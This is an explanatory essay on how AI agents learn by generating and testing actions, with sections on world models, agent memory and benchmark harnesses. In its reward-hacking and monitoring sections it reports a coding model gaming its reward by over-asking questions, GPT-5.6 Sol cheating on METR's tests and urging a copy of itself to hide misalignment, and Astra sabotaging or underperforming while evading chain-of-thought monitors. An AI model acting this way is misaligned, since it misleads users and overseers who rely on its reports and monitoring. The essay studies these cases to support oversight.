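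The second habit was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so the model couldn't lose reward on code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are often useful, but nothing in the reward kept the model from asking too many, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

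Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are harder to get away with in real use than in simulation. A simulated task has only its score, but real users want their work done and complain when it isn't, so each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. This is a good argument where users can see the failure. They can easily tell when a model keeps asking questions, but they may keep an edit for months before discovering it was wrong, and until then the reward would count it as a success.

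### A model whose cheating spoiled the measurement

Reward hacking also makes it harder to find out what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR's test suite has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

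METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's ability depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

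| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and the upper end of the middle interval equals more than five years of full-time work. METR warns that none of the three figures is a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and 270 hours is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure. Based on other benchmarks and the general trend, METR thought the model was probably not much more capable than the best other models of the time.

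None of the scoring rules shows what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting the tasks it cheated on as failures underrates the model if it could have solved some of them honestly, and counting them as successes overrates it if it would have failed some of them without cheating.

The evaluation doesn't show that training by reward caused the cheating. METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. But one would expect this sort of cheating if some training tasks had loopholes like the one in the worked example.

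METR also reports misbehaviour beyond the tests. The incidents that OpenAI shared with it included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was reassured that this conduct was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. It praised OpenAI for not training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, since it might only have learned to avoid detection. Lowering the reward for exploits that a monitor catches could have this effect, because it favours the exploits that the monitor misses.

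OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions but cautions readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Why a miswired model can survive

Dennett's animal with reversed reinforcers dies because natural selection tests it independently of its rewards. A language model also faces a second test when its developers decide whether to release it, but this test is much less independent of its rewards. Developers judge a model largely by its evaluation scores, and if the evaluations have the same loopholes as the training tasks, an exploit that earns reward in training also helps the model pass the evaluations. A model that has learned the wrong thing may then be deployed to millions of people.

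The second test protects people only as far as it measures something the first one missed. Cursor's monitoring did this by counting how often Composer edited code, which the reward had ignored. METR did it by examining how GPT-5.6 Sol had passed its tests. Both models failed the second test, but neither suffered anything like the animal's death. Cursor changed the reward and continued training, which is faster than waiting for a new generation but depends on somebody noticing the fault.

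### What the reward selected for

Dennett argued that psychologists should keep the law of effect because Skinner's theory resembles Darwin's. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010), in *What Darwin Got Wrong*, used the same resemblance to attack Darwin. They accept that species share ancestors but deny that natural selection explains how species came to differ. They argue that both theories consist of a random generator of traits and a filter, and that it is odd for everyone to still believe Darwin if hardly anyone still believes Skinner.

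Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's best-known objection concerns traits that always occur together. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Biologists say that natural selection favoured hearts for pumping, but every ancestor with a pumping heart also had a thumping one, so selection for thumping would have left the same survivors. A breeder could select for one trait and ignore the other, but natural selection has no mind and so cannot. It also responds only to what actually happens, so it makes no difference whether animals with silent hearts would have survived. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini conclude that the theory does not explain how the filter works. They consider Skinner's theory false but Darwin's "empty", since Skinner at least stated laws by which reward strengthens habits.

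Most philosophers of biology reply that selection depends on causes, and that when two traits occur together, it may be that only one of them helps the animal survive. Elliott Sober had illustrated this in the 1980s with a toy that sorts balls by size. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. The toy does this without a mind, and nobody has to imagine small red balls for it to be sorting by size. Similarly, the heart's pumping keeps an animal alive, and the thumping sound it makes doesn't. Biologists can often confirm such claims by finding or creating cases in which one trait occurs without the other.

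This seems a sufficient answer for Darwin. It is less comforting for developers who train language models, because they want the model to solve the problem but know the reward comes from passing the checker. As long as every answer that passes is also correct, developers can't tell the two apart from the scores.

The policy-gradient rule strengthens an action only if it earns more reward than average. If the honest solution and the exploit both passed 90% of the time, each would earn the average reward, and the expected update would be zero. Training would then favor neither, and the balance between them would depend on what the model had learned in pretraining and on chance.

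The practical remedy follows from the reply to Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini. Developers can add tasks on which an honest solution passes and an exploit fails, so that training rewards only the honest solution. They can also test the finished model on such tasks, as a biologist might test a heart that pumps silently. Both methods require developers to know or guess what the exploit is.

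## Machines that test actions in a model of the world

A machine that learns only from reward has to perform a bad action before it can learn to avoid it. The robots with a Consequence Engine avoided many such mistakes by simulating their options first, but programmers had written their simulator by hand. Dreamer, a series of agents that Danijar Hafner has developed with colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, learns a simulator from experience and then practises inside it.

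### How Dreamer learns

The third version of Dreamer consists of three neural networks (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*). The world model predicts what an action would lead to, the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, and the actor chooses actions. All three learn at the same time, while the agent plays.

The world model learns from recordings of the agent's own play. It compresses each image into a short code and keeps a running summary of what has happened. Given the agent's action, it predicts the next code before it receives the next image, and training moves the prediction closer to the code computed from that image. The model must also reconstruct the image from the code, which keeps the codes informative, and predict the reward and whether the game will continue. Given five images from an unfamiliar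 video and a list of actions, the trained model can predict the next 45 images.

This part of the learning is instructive, like the pretraining of a language model, because the next image supplies the right answer. It depends little on reward. In an earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) stopped different training signals from shaping the codes and found that Dreamer's performance depended mainly on reconstructing images. Tolman's unfed rats seem to have learned their maze in a similar way.

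The actor learns by trial and error, but its trials take place inside the world model. Starting from a recorded moment, the actor picks an action, the model predicts the next code and reward, and the actor picks again, for 16 steps. Many consequences take longer than that to appear, so the critic estimates what would follow. The calculation gives each imagined step *t* a return,

*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*c*ₜ[(1 − λ)*v*ₜ + λ*R*ₜ₊₁].

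*r*ₜ is the predicted reward and *v*ₜ is the critic's estimate. *c*ₜ is 0 if the model predicts that the game ends and 1 if it continues. λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the later imagined steps count compared with the critic's estimate. γ is 0.997 and makes distant rewards count for less, so a reward 1,000 steps away has about 5% of its full value. The policy-gradient rule then updates the actor, using a scaled version of *R*ₜ − *v*ₜ in place of the reward. An action becomes more likely if its imagined outcome is better than the critic's estimate.

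Dreamer outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots, using the same settings throughout. Its best-known result is in the video game *Minecraft*, where a player has to find or make a series of items before mining a diamond. This takes experienced people about 20 minutes. Earlier programs needed recordings of human play or a carefully designed series of lessons. Dreamer used neither, and every agent the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps. Each trained on one graphics processor for nine days, while VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that learned from human play, used 720 processors for the same time. The researchers did change how blocks break, because a learner that acts partly at random rarely holds a key down long enough to break one.

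Dreamer played for a hundred million steps, or about 1,400 hours, and made mistakes in the game itself throughout. Testing actions in its model reduced the number of trials it needed in the game but did not eliminate them.

### Learning from recordings alone

Dreamer 4 made no trials in the real video game until researchers tested it after training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The world model first learned to predict the recordings, then the actor learned to imitate the players, and finally the actor improved by trial and error inside the model.

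In 1,000 hour-long episodes, the agent made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. It found diamonds in 0.7% of episodes, which no earlier agent had done by learning only from recordings. Practice inside the model helped most with the hardest items, which an agent that only imitated people rarely obtained.

The researchers also tested the world model by having a person play inside it. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model. That earlier model tended to finish a wall by itself after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model takes into account only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

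### Imagining in practice and imagining before each move

Once Dreamer's actor starts playing, it picks actions directly from the current situation "without lookahead". MuZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), instead searches through possible continuations in a learned model before each move. For this search, the model only has to estimate which moves look promising, how good the position is and what reward comes next; it doesn't have to reproduce the board. MuZero played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level and achieved the best results at the time on Atari games, though Dreamer later outperformed it on Atari with a fraction of the computing power.

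MuZero clearly meets the strict criterion for a Popperian creature, since it works out where moves lead and chooses on that basis. Dreamer is harder to classify because it meets the criterion only while it practises. When it plays, its actor acts from habit, like a Skinnerian creature, but it formed the habit in imagination. This imagined practice closely resembles the inner environment in Dennett's 1974 paper, which gives feedback on potential actions.

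The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose a bridge collapses and both agents learn that it is gone. An agent that searches before each move can use the corrected model immediately and take another route. An agent like Dreamer may keep heading for the bridge until its actor has practised in the corrected model, but it can act faster because it doesn't have to search before each move.

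### Web agents that predict each click

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about websites, so they may already be able to predict what a click will do. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built an agent called WebDreamer on this idea. At each step, a language model proposes several actions and discards any that look irrelevant. It then writes a short description of how each remaining action would change the page. It scores each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and WebDreamer performs the action with the highest average score.

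Gu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to propose and score actions, and compared several models as the simulator. The percentages are the share of tasks the agent completed.

| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts directly | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Simulates with GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Simulates with a small general model | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
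| Simulates with the same small model, trained on web interactions | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| Explores real pages and goes back | 26.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

Simulation with GPT-4o beat acting directly on all three benchmarks, although the gain on Mind2Web-Live was only five tasks out of 104. When the small general model made the predictions, the agent did slightly worse on two of the three benchmarks than it did without simulation. A simulator, like the screen of the creature with ten possible actions, helps only if it is fairly accurate.

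To check whether the agent improved just because it compared several options before acting, Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the language model score the proposed actions directly. This helped a little, but much less than simulation did. Simulating further ahead didn't help. With two or three imagined steps, the model began to propose clicks on things that weren't on its own predicted page, so every option started to look reasonable.

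A later study, which used desktop software instead of websites, found much less benefit. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran WebDreamer's method with an open model on 360 tasks. An agent that scored its options without simulating them completed 43.8% of them within 15 steps. Adding WebDreamer's one-step predictions lowered this to 41.4%.

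Nguyen and colleagues then removed prediction errors by saving the state of a virtual computer, performing each candidate action, taking a screenshot and restoring the computer. Even when the agent could see true screenshots from two steps ahead, its success rate rose only to 48.0%. In 2,116 failed runs with true screenshots, the agent's most common error was misjudging whether the task was finished. For example, it might see that the work would still be incomplete and stop anyway. Another language model sorted these failures, so the categories are approximate.

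A written tutorial for the task, without any simulation, helped the agent more than perfect foresight and raised its success rate to 51.7%. When the agent already had a tutorial, adding the true screenshots made no significant difference. The tutorial helped these agents more than simulation did, whereas Dennett thought his pilot's book was probably a weaker way to learn than a flight simulator.

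The two studies used different tasks and models, and Nguyen and colleagues tested only three fairly small models from one family, so a stronger model might make better use of the screenshots. But their result shows that a Popperian creature needs a good evaluator as much as a good model of the world. Winfield and Blackmore had reached the same conclusion when they built their robots.

### Whether a chain of thought is an internal trial

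Many language models now write a chain of thought before they answer or act. It often contains what looks like a Popperian test, in which the model considers an action, describes what would go wrong and picks something else. Such a model meets the lenient criterion, because information about the world influences its choice before it acts. It meets the strict criterion only if its description of the consequences affects the choice.

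WebDreamer's scores always determine its action, because its program performs whichever action scores highest. In an ordinary chain of thought, however, the network could already favour an answer and produce reasons that have no influence on it. One could test this by altering the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

Some indirect evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of its model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sometimes carry out sabotage without revealing it in its reasoning. In those cases, the visible text must have left out some of what led to the action.

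However, OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, the model relies on its written steps for hard tasks, and those steps could be a real internal trial. It may not need them for easy tasks, so the same model might meet the strict criterion on hard tasks but only the lenient one on easy tasks.

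### What a competent agent must know

A machine may also learn a model of the world without anyone building one in. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can achieve a wide range of long-term goals must have learned such a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal one.

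Their theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal and then acts. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's probability of achieving a goal must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's failure rate. The environment must have a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent must be able to observe the current state fully.

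The proof extracts the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose we want to know how often a door opens when the agent pushes it. We could let the agent aim for the door to open either at most 20 times in 100 pushes or more than 20 times, and see which it attempts. Then we raise the number and repeat the test. If the door opens 30% of the time, a competent agent will switch from the second aim to the first at around 30, so its choices reveal the probability even if it has never expressed it.

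Let *P* be the true probability of some transition and *P̂* the estimate extracted from the agent. Richens and colleagues show that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error can be as large as 0.75 when goals have only two steps, so the bound is almost uninformative. With 101 steps, the error is at most 0.07. An agent with a failure rate of 90% on goals of 1,001 steps must know the probability about equally well. Competence at long goals therefore requires accurate knowledge, even in agents that usually fail.

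The theorem also allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. If a transition happens only 1% of the time, the possible error at 101 steps is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could behave as though the event never happened. Rare accidents are often what people most want an agent to anticipate. A second theorem shows that nobody can extract a useful model from the behaviour of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, even if it pursues them perfectly.

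*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment. This addresses a common objection that real environments don't satisfy the original assumptions, since agents rarely observe everything.

More importantly for Dennett's tower, the theorem shows only that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model. It does not show that the agent consults that information. A table listing the right action for every situation and goal would contain the same information without predicting anything. It would count as Popperian only by the lenient criterion, if at all.

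### The taxi drivers' map of Manhattan

Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for such a model in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and found something much less coherent. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained transformers on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each network received a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, and learned to predict the next turn.

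They then tried to draw the street map that would explain the routes the network produced. They kept the real intersections and assumed the network was following real streets until one of its routes made this impossible. Even so, the resulting map included streets that could not physically exist. When the researchers added errors to genuine routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the map they recovered was much closer to the real one, so a few slips in an otherwise sound map don't explain the impossible streets.

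This doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because a model can predict the next turn on ordinary journeys well without being competent at a wide range of goals. But it shows that a model can perform well on familiar tasks even when its behaviour doesn't fit any possible map.

Later work is more favorable to the network. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used a deeper network, with 48 layers, and reports that depth improved performance substantially while extra width had little effect. It also used different test journeys, which did not require longer planning than the training journeys, so that a failure to plan would not be mistaken for a fault in the map.

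*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined the inside of a taxi network instead of its routes. The network, trained on random walks through the city, contained a highly accurate map. Changing the network's internal activity showed that it uses this map to navigate. The impossible streets might therefore come from faults in how a network locates itself and finds its way on its map, rather than from faults in the map. The finding applies to the network trained on random walks, which may cover the streets more evenly than sensible taxi routes do.

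### Trials that harm nobody

The most obvious benefit of testing actions in a model is that mistakes there do no damage. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 from recordings partly because letting a half-trained robot learn in the physical world is often unsafe. An agent that explores the web by clicking can place an order or change somebody's privacy settings, and may be unable to undo it. WebDreamer was compared with an agent that explored real pages, but this was possible only because the researchers had set up their own copies of the websites and could reset them.

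People can use a world model to test an agent as well as to train it. *DreamTest* (2026) describes a system that learns how an environment responds to a trained agent. Given a possible starting situation, the system generates an episode and predicts whether the agent would fail. Testers can search through many dangerous situations this way without causing accidents. If the model predicts a failure that wouldn't really occur, they can discover the error in a controlled real trial. A failure that the model cannot predict is more likely to harm them.

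### Why planners overrate their own plans

A planner chooses the action its model rates highest, and a high rating may come from an error in the model. Suppose a robot is choosing among 30 actions, all of them worthless, and its model estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The robot picks the action with the highest estimate. The highest of 30 such errors is, on average, about two standard deviations above zero, so the worthless action it picks will look good.

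Picking the option with the highest estimated value tends to select one whose value has been overestimated, which is also why the Darwin Gödel Machine's best score was too high. If the options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, the expected overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two options and 3.2 with 1,000. A more thorough search through a flawed model can therefore raise the planner's estimate of its plan without improving the plan.

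The errors are also likely to be largest for unusual actions, because the model has less data on them. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for 15 familiar actions among the 30 worthless ones, and 2 for the other 15, which are unfamiliar. The action with the highest predicted value will be an unfamiliar one more than 99% of the time, so the planner would seem to prefer unusual actions even though it wasn't designed to.

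Training a policy inside a model makes the problem worse, because each update makes overrated actions more likely. This resembles reward hacking, except that the learner exploits a flaw in the model rather than in the checker. An agent that keeps acting in the real environment has some protection, since an overrated action does worse there than the model predicted, and the model can learn from the error. Dreamer 4 had no such protection while it trained. Training only inside a model avoids harmful real trials, but it also removes the corrections that real trials provide.

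Dreamer 4's training included two precautions that should help. The world model learned to make predictions from a representative sample of play instead of mostly successful stretches, which might have made it predict success too readily. The training also penalised the actor for moving too far from a frozen copy that imitated human players. *Dream to Remember* (2026), a study of robots that practise in world models, was more cautious. It treated one of its models as too inaccurate for optimising a policy inside it, and used that model only for rehearsal.

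Averaging several models can also reduce the overestimate. If four models make independent errors of the same size, averaging them halves the error, and the best of the 30 actions then looks only about one standard deviation of a single model's error too good. Averaging does not remove a mistake that all four models share.

### What observers no longer see

A Skinnerian creature usually reveals a dangerous tendency through its mistakes, but a Popperian creature may reject most of its dangerous plans before anyone can observe them. In WebDreamer's tests on a classified-advertising site, the agent that explored real pages averaged 9.9 steps per task, while WebDreamer averaged 4.1. Some of the steps WebDreamer avoided were wrong turns that an observer could have noticed.

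Suppose, for illustration, that an agent comes up with a harmful plan in one task out of 1,000 and carries out every such plan. A test with 3,000 tasks would reveal the problem about 95% of the time. If a second agent comes up with harmful plans just as often but rejects nine out of ten of them, the same test would reveal the problem only about 26% of the time. The second agent is safer per task, but its developers are more likely to release it without knowing that it comes up with harmful plans, and it may then perform far more tasks than they tested.

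A written chain of thought can restore some of the missing evidence, because it may record the plans the agent rejected. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called monitoring chains of thought valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's coverage of Astra. OpenAI now monitors its models' chains of thought internally, and it has extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of Astra that involves tools.

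But Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI describing a "substantial decrease". OpenAI stresses that its most worrying results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra generally behaves better. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

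Those flags are hard to interpret when monitorability has fallen. If the monitors caught half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour, the number of flags would halve even if the model behaved no better. METR had raised this concern about successors to GPT-5.6 Sol. Other tests support OpenAI's more favourable view, including some in realistic workplace settings where Astra took fewer destructive actions.

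Future models may be even harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing each word. Several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

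An agent that can predict consequences may also be able to predict when people are testing it. Ofria's digital organisms behaved differently during their test without any internal model. A Popperian agent could in principle do this in a situation that was new to it, by predicting that someone would check the result. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade the monitors, could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without the monitors detecting it. This shows that the model can hide its abilities, but not that it recognises tests and does so unprompted.

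OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment that don't depend on reading its chain of thought. The method of Richens and colleagues suggests one possibility, since it infers an agent's expectations from its choices. But it assumes that the agent is trying to achieve the goals it is given, so an agent that underperformed on purpose would produce misleading results here too.

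## Language-model agents with tools and external memory

Nguyen and colleagues' desktop agents benefited more from a written tutorial than from an accurate preview of their next two actions' effects. Using a method that someone else worked out belongs on the fourth floor of Dennett's tower, where creatures think with words and tools from their culture. Many language-model agents now do this routinely when they follow written instructions or run software that people made. They also take notes and sometimes save a method for later. The program around the model, which engineers call a harness, passes the model's commands to the tools, returns the results and determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see.

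### One task in two sessions

Suppose a company has an agent copy its suppliers' invoices into a spreadsheet every month. The agent first reads its instructions and a list of the skills installed on its computer. A skill is a folder of written directions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts or reference files. The list gives only each skill's name and a short description, and the agent opens the full skill if the description looks useful. Here people have generated the candidate skills, and the language model tests them for relevance.

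No skill fits, so the model writes a program to read the invoices. The model is now the generator, and the computer is the first tester, because it either runs the program or reports an error. When one supplier's file causes a crash, the model reads the error message, repairs the program and writes a note about the file's odd format. The note's only test is the model's own judgement that it is correct and worth keeping.

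The agent then compares the spreadsheet's total with the total on the invoices, a check that bookkeepers used long before computers. The totals match, so the agent saves the program as a new skill. But one supplier writes the month before the day, and the program has read 3/4 as 3 April instead of 4 March, an error that comparing totals can't reveal.

A month later, a new session begins with the same weights. They contain no trace of the first session, so everything the agent learned from it, including the mistake, is in its files. The agent finds its skill in the list and finishes the job much faster. The saved program now does most of the generating, and the agent still tests the result by comparing totals. The totals match again, so more wrong dates go into the spreadsheet undetected.

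### Voyager's library of programs

Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an influential early agent of this kind, played *Minecraft*, the game in which Dreamer learned to find diamonds. Dreamer learned by changing the weights of its networks, whereas Voyager, which was built on OpenAI's GPT-4, stored what it learned as programs without changing GPT-4's weights.

In Voyager, GPT-4 proposed the next task, based on what the agent owned and had already done, and wrote a program to carry it out. The game ran the program and returned error messages or other feedback, for example that the agent needed seven more iron ingots. GPT-4 then revised the program, for up to four rounds. A separate copy of GPT-4 judged whether the task had succeeded, and only programs that passed went into the library. For each new task, the system retrieved the five most relevant programs, which GPT-4 could use as parts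 of a new one.

To test the library, Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and set it four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with its library and in 11 without it, so the main benefit was speed. With the library, making a golden sword took 18 rounds of prompting instead of 30, and making a compass took 18 instead of 26. The library made more difference to another agent, AutoGPT, which failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four when the researchers gave it Voyager's programs. AutoGPT had not helped write these programs, much as the user of Gregory's scissors did not help design them.

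Voyager also made its first wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, but little of this speedup came from the library. Without the library, Voyager needed seven rounds of prompting to reach this stage instead of six.

### Results with and without memory

More recent agents often store written advice instead of programs. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an agent works through a series of web tasks without being told whether it has succeeded. After each task, a language model judges the attempt, and the system extracts short lessons from both successes and failures. It retrieves the relevant lessons for later tasks. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised the success rate on the WebArena benchmark from 40.5% to 48.8%. Storing records of earlier attempts instead of lessons raised it only to 42.1%. This result suggests that a frozen model can learn more from written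 notes than from its raw attempts, which Kwon and colleagues had left as an open question.

*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports a larger gain from memory on repeated versions of the same tasks. An agent that carried its observations from one version to the next solved 64 of 100 on the first attempt, compared with 48 for an agent that started fresh each time. After feedback from an automatic checker, the two agents solved 74 and 60, respectively.

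Memory can also make an agent worse. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In a separate test of three of these combinations, the agent wrote its own skills before starting a task, and it scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, sometimes writing them took effort away from the task, and sometimes they contained errors stated with confidence.

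These agents wrote down what they predicted would work before they tried it. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead had a model write skills from records of completed attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, OpenAI's Codex agent solved 59.4% of the tasks without memory. A skill based on five successful attempts raised this to 75.5%, while one based on five failed attempts lowered it to 51.6%. Giving Codex a cleaned-up record of the five successful attempts instead of a skill lowered it further, to 44.5%, though the same kind of record helped Google's Gemini agent.

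The best machine-written skills come from systems that test them repeatedly. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one agent revises another's skills over several rounds by studying failed attempts, proposing changes and trying them out. An independent reviewer rejects any version that makes no real change or that the other agent never opens. On 83 tasks from SkillsBench, the resulting skills did better than human-written ones.

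The results follow a pattern when we sort them by what had tested the stored text.

| What the agent received | What had tested it | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills it had just written itself (Tao and colleagues) | Nothing | 45.5% | 42.9% |
| A skill from five failed attempts (Jiang and colleagues) | Task checks, which the attempts failed | 59.4% | 51.6% |
| Lessons from its own attempts (Ouyang and colleagues) | A language model's judgement | 40.5% | 48.8% |
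| Skills written by people (Tao and colleagues) | Human experience and review | 45.5% | 56.4% |
| A skill from five successful attempts (Jiang and colleagues) | Task checks, which the attempts passed | 59.4% | 75.5% |
| Skills revised over several rounds (Tao and colleagues) | Repeated trials and a reviewer | 45.5% | 60.7% |

The rows come from three benchmarks, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable between studies. Within the table, memory lowered performance only where the stored text had passed no test, roughly as Dennett's theory would predict. Passing a test was not always enough, since the cleaned-up record that lowered Codex's score to 44.5% came from successful attempts. The comparison between people and machines in the Skill∞ study is also uneven, because the system could try out its skills and see the scores, whereas the people had written theirs independently of the benchmark.

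*When Not to Imitate* (2026) found that skills taken only from successful attempts can lead an agent to copy a procedure where it doesn't apply. It proposes storing each skill with the conditions under which it works. Choosing among skills is also difficult. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that human-written skills helped less when agents had to decide for themselves which ones to load, and less still when irrelevant skills were among them.

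### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

An agent also needs memory within a single task, and the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how much this can matter. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people, who can solve all the games.

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter. These scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts, so comparing the harnesses at the same level is fairer.

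| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model writes notes that anyone can read and must select which ones to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation grows long, it also replaces the earlier part with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

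The weights were the same in both cases, so a better model doesn't explain the difference. Extra tools probably don't explain it either, because ARC Prize does not let models run code or search the web unless it says so. The difference also isn't evidence for skill libraries, since the features in question help the model keep track of the game it is playing.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) gives a plausible explanation. The company had noticed that its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every action in the official harness, though it could still see its recent moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the oldest part disappeared as well. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output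 tokens.

Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize reports a score with only one of the two features switched on, so we can't tell how much each contributes. In the bottom row of the table, the adapter still adds 61.5 points. If Astra really does no private reasoning at that setting, retained reasoning can't explain this gain, and better management of the game's history may matter a great deal. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so part of the gap may arise because Astra performs badly in a harness it wasn't trained for.

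The safest conclusion is that the gap comes from how the harness preserves the model's earlier work. This fits Dennett's point about credit assignment, because an agent that can no longer see why it made a move will struggle to identify which of its ideas was wrong.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement. Other companies' models may also depend heavily on the harness. Strands Agents, a harness vendor, claims an unverified 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%.

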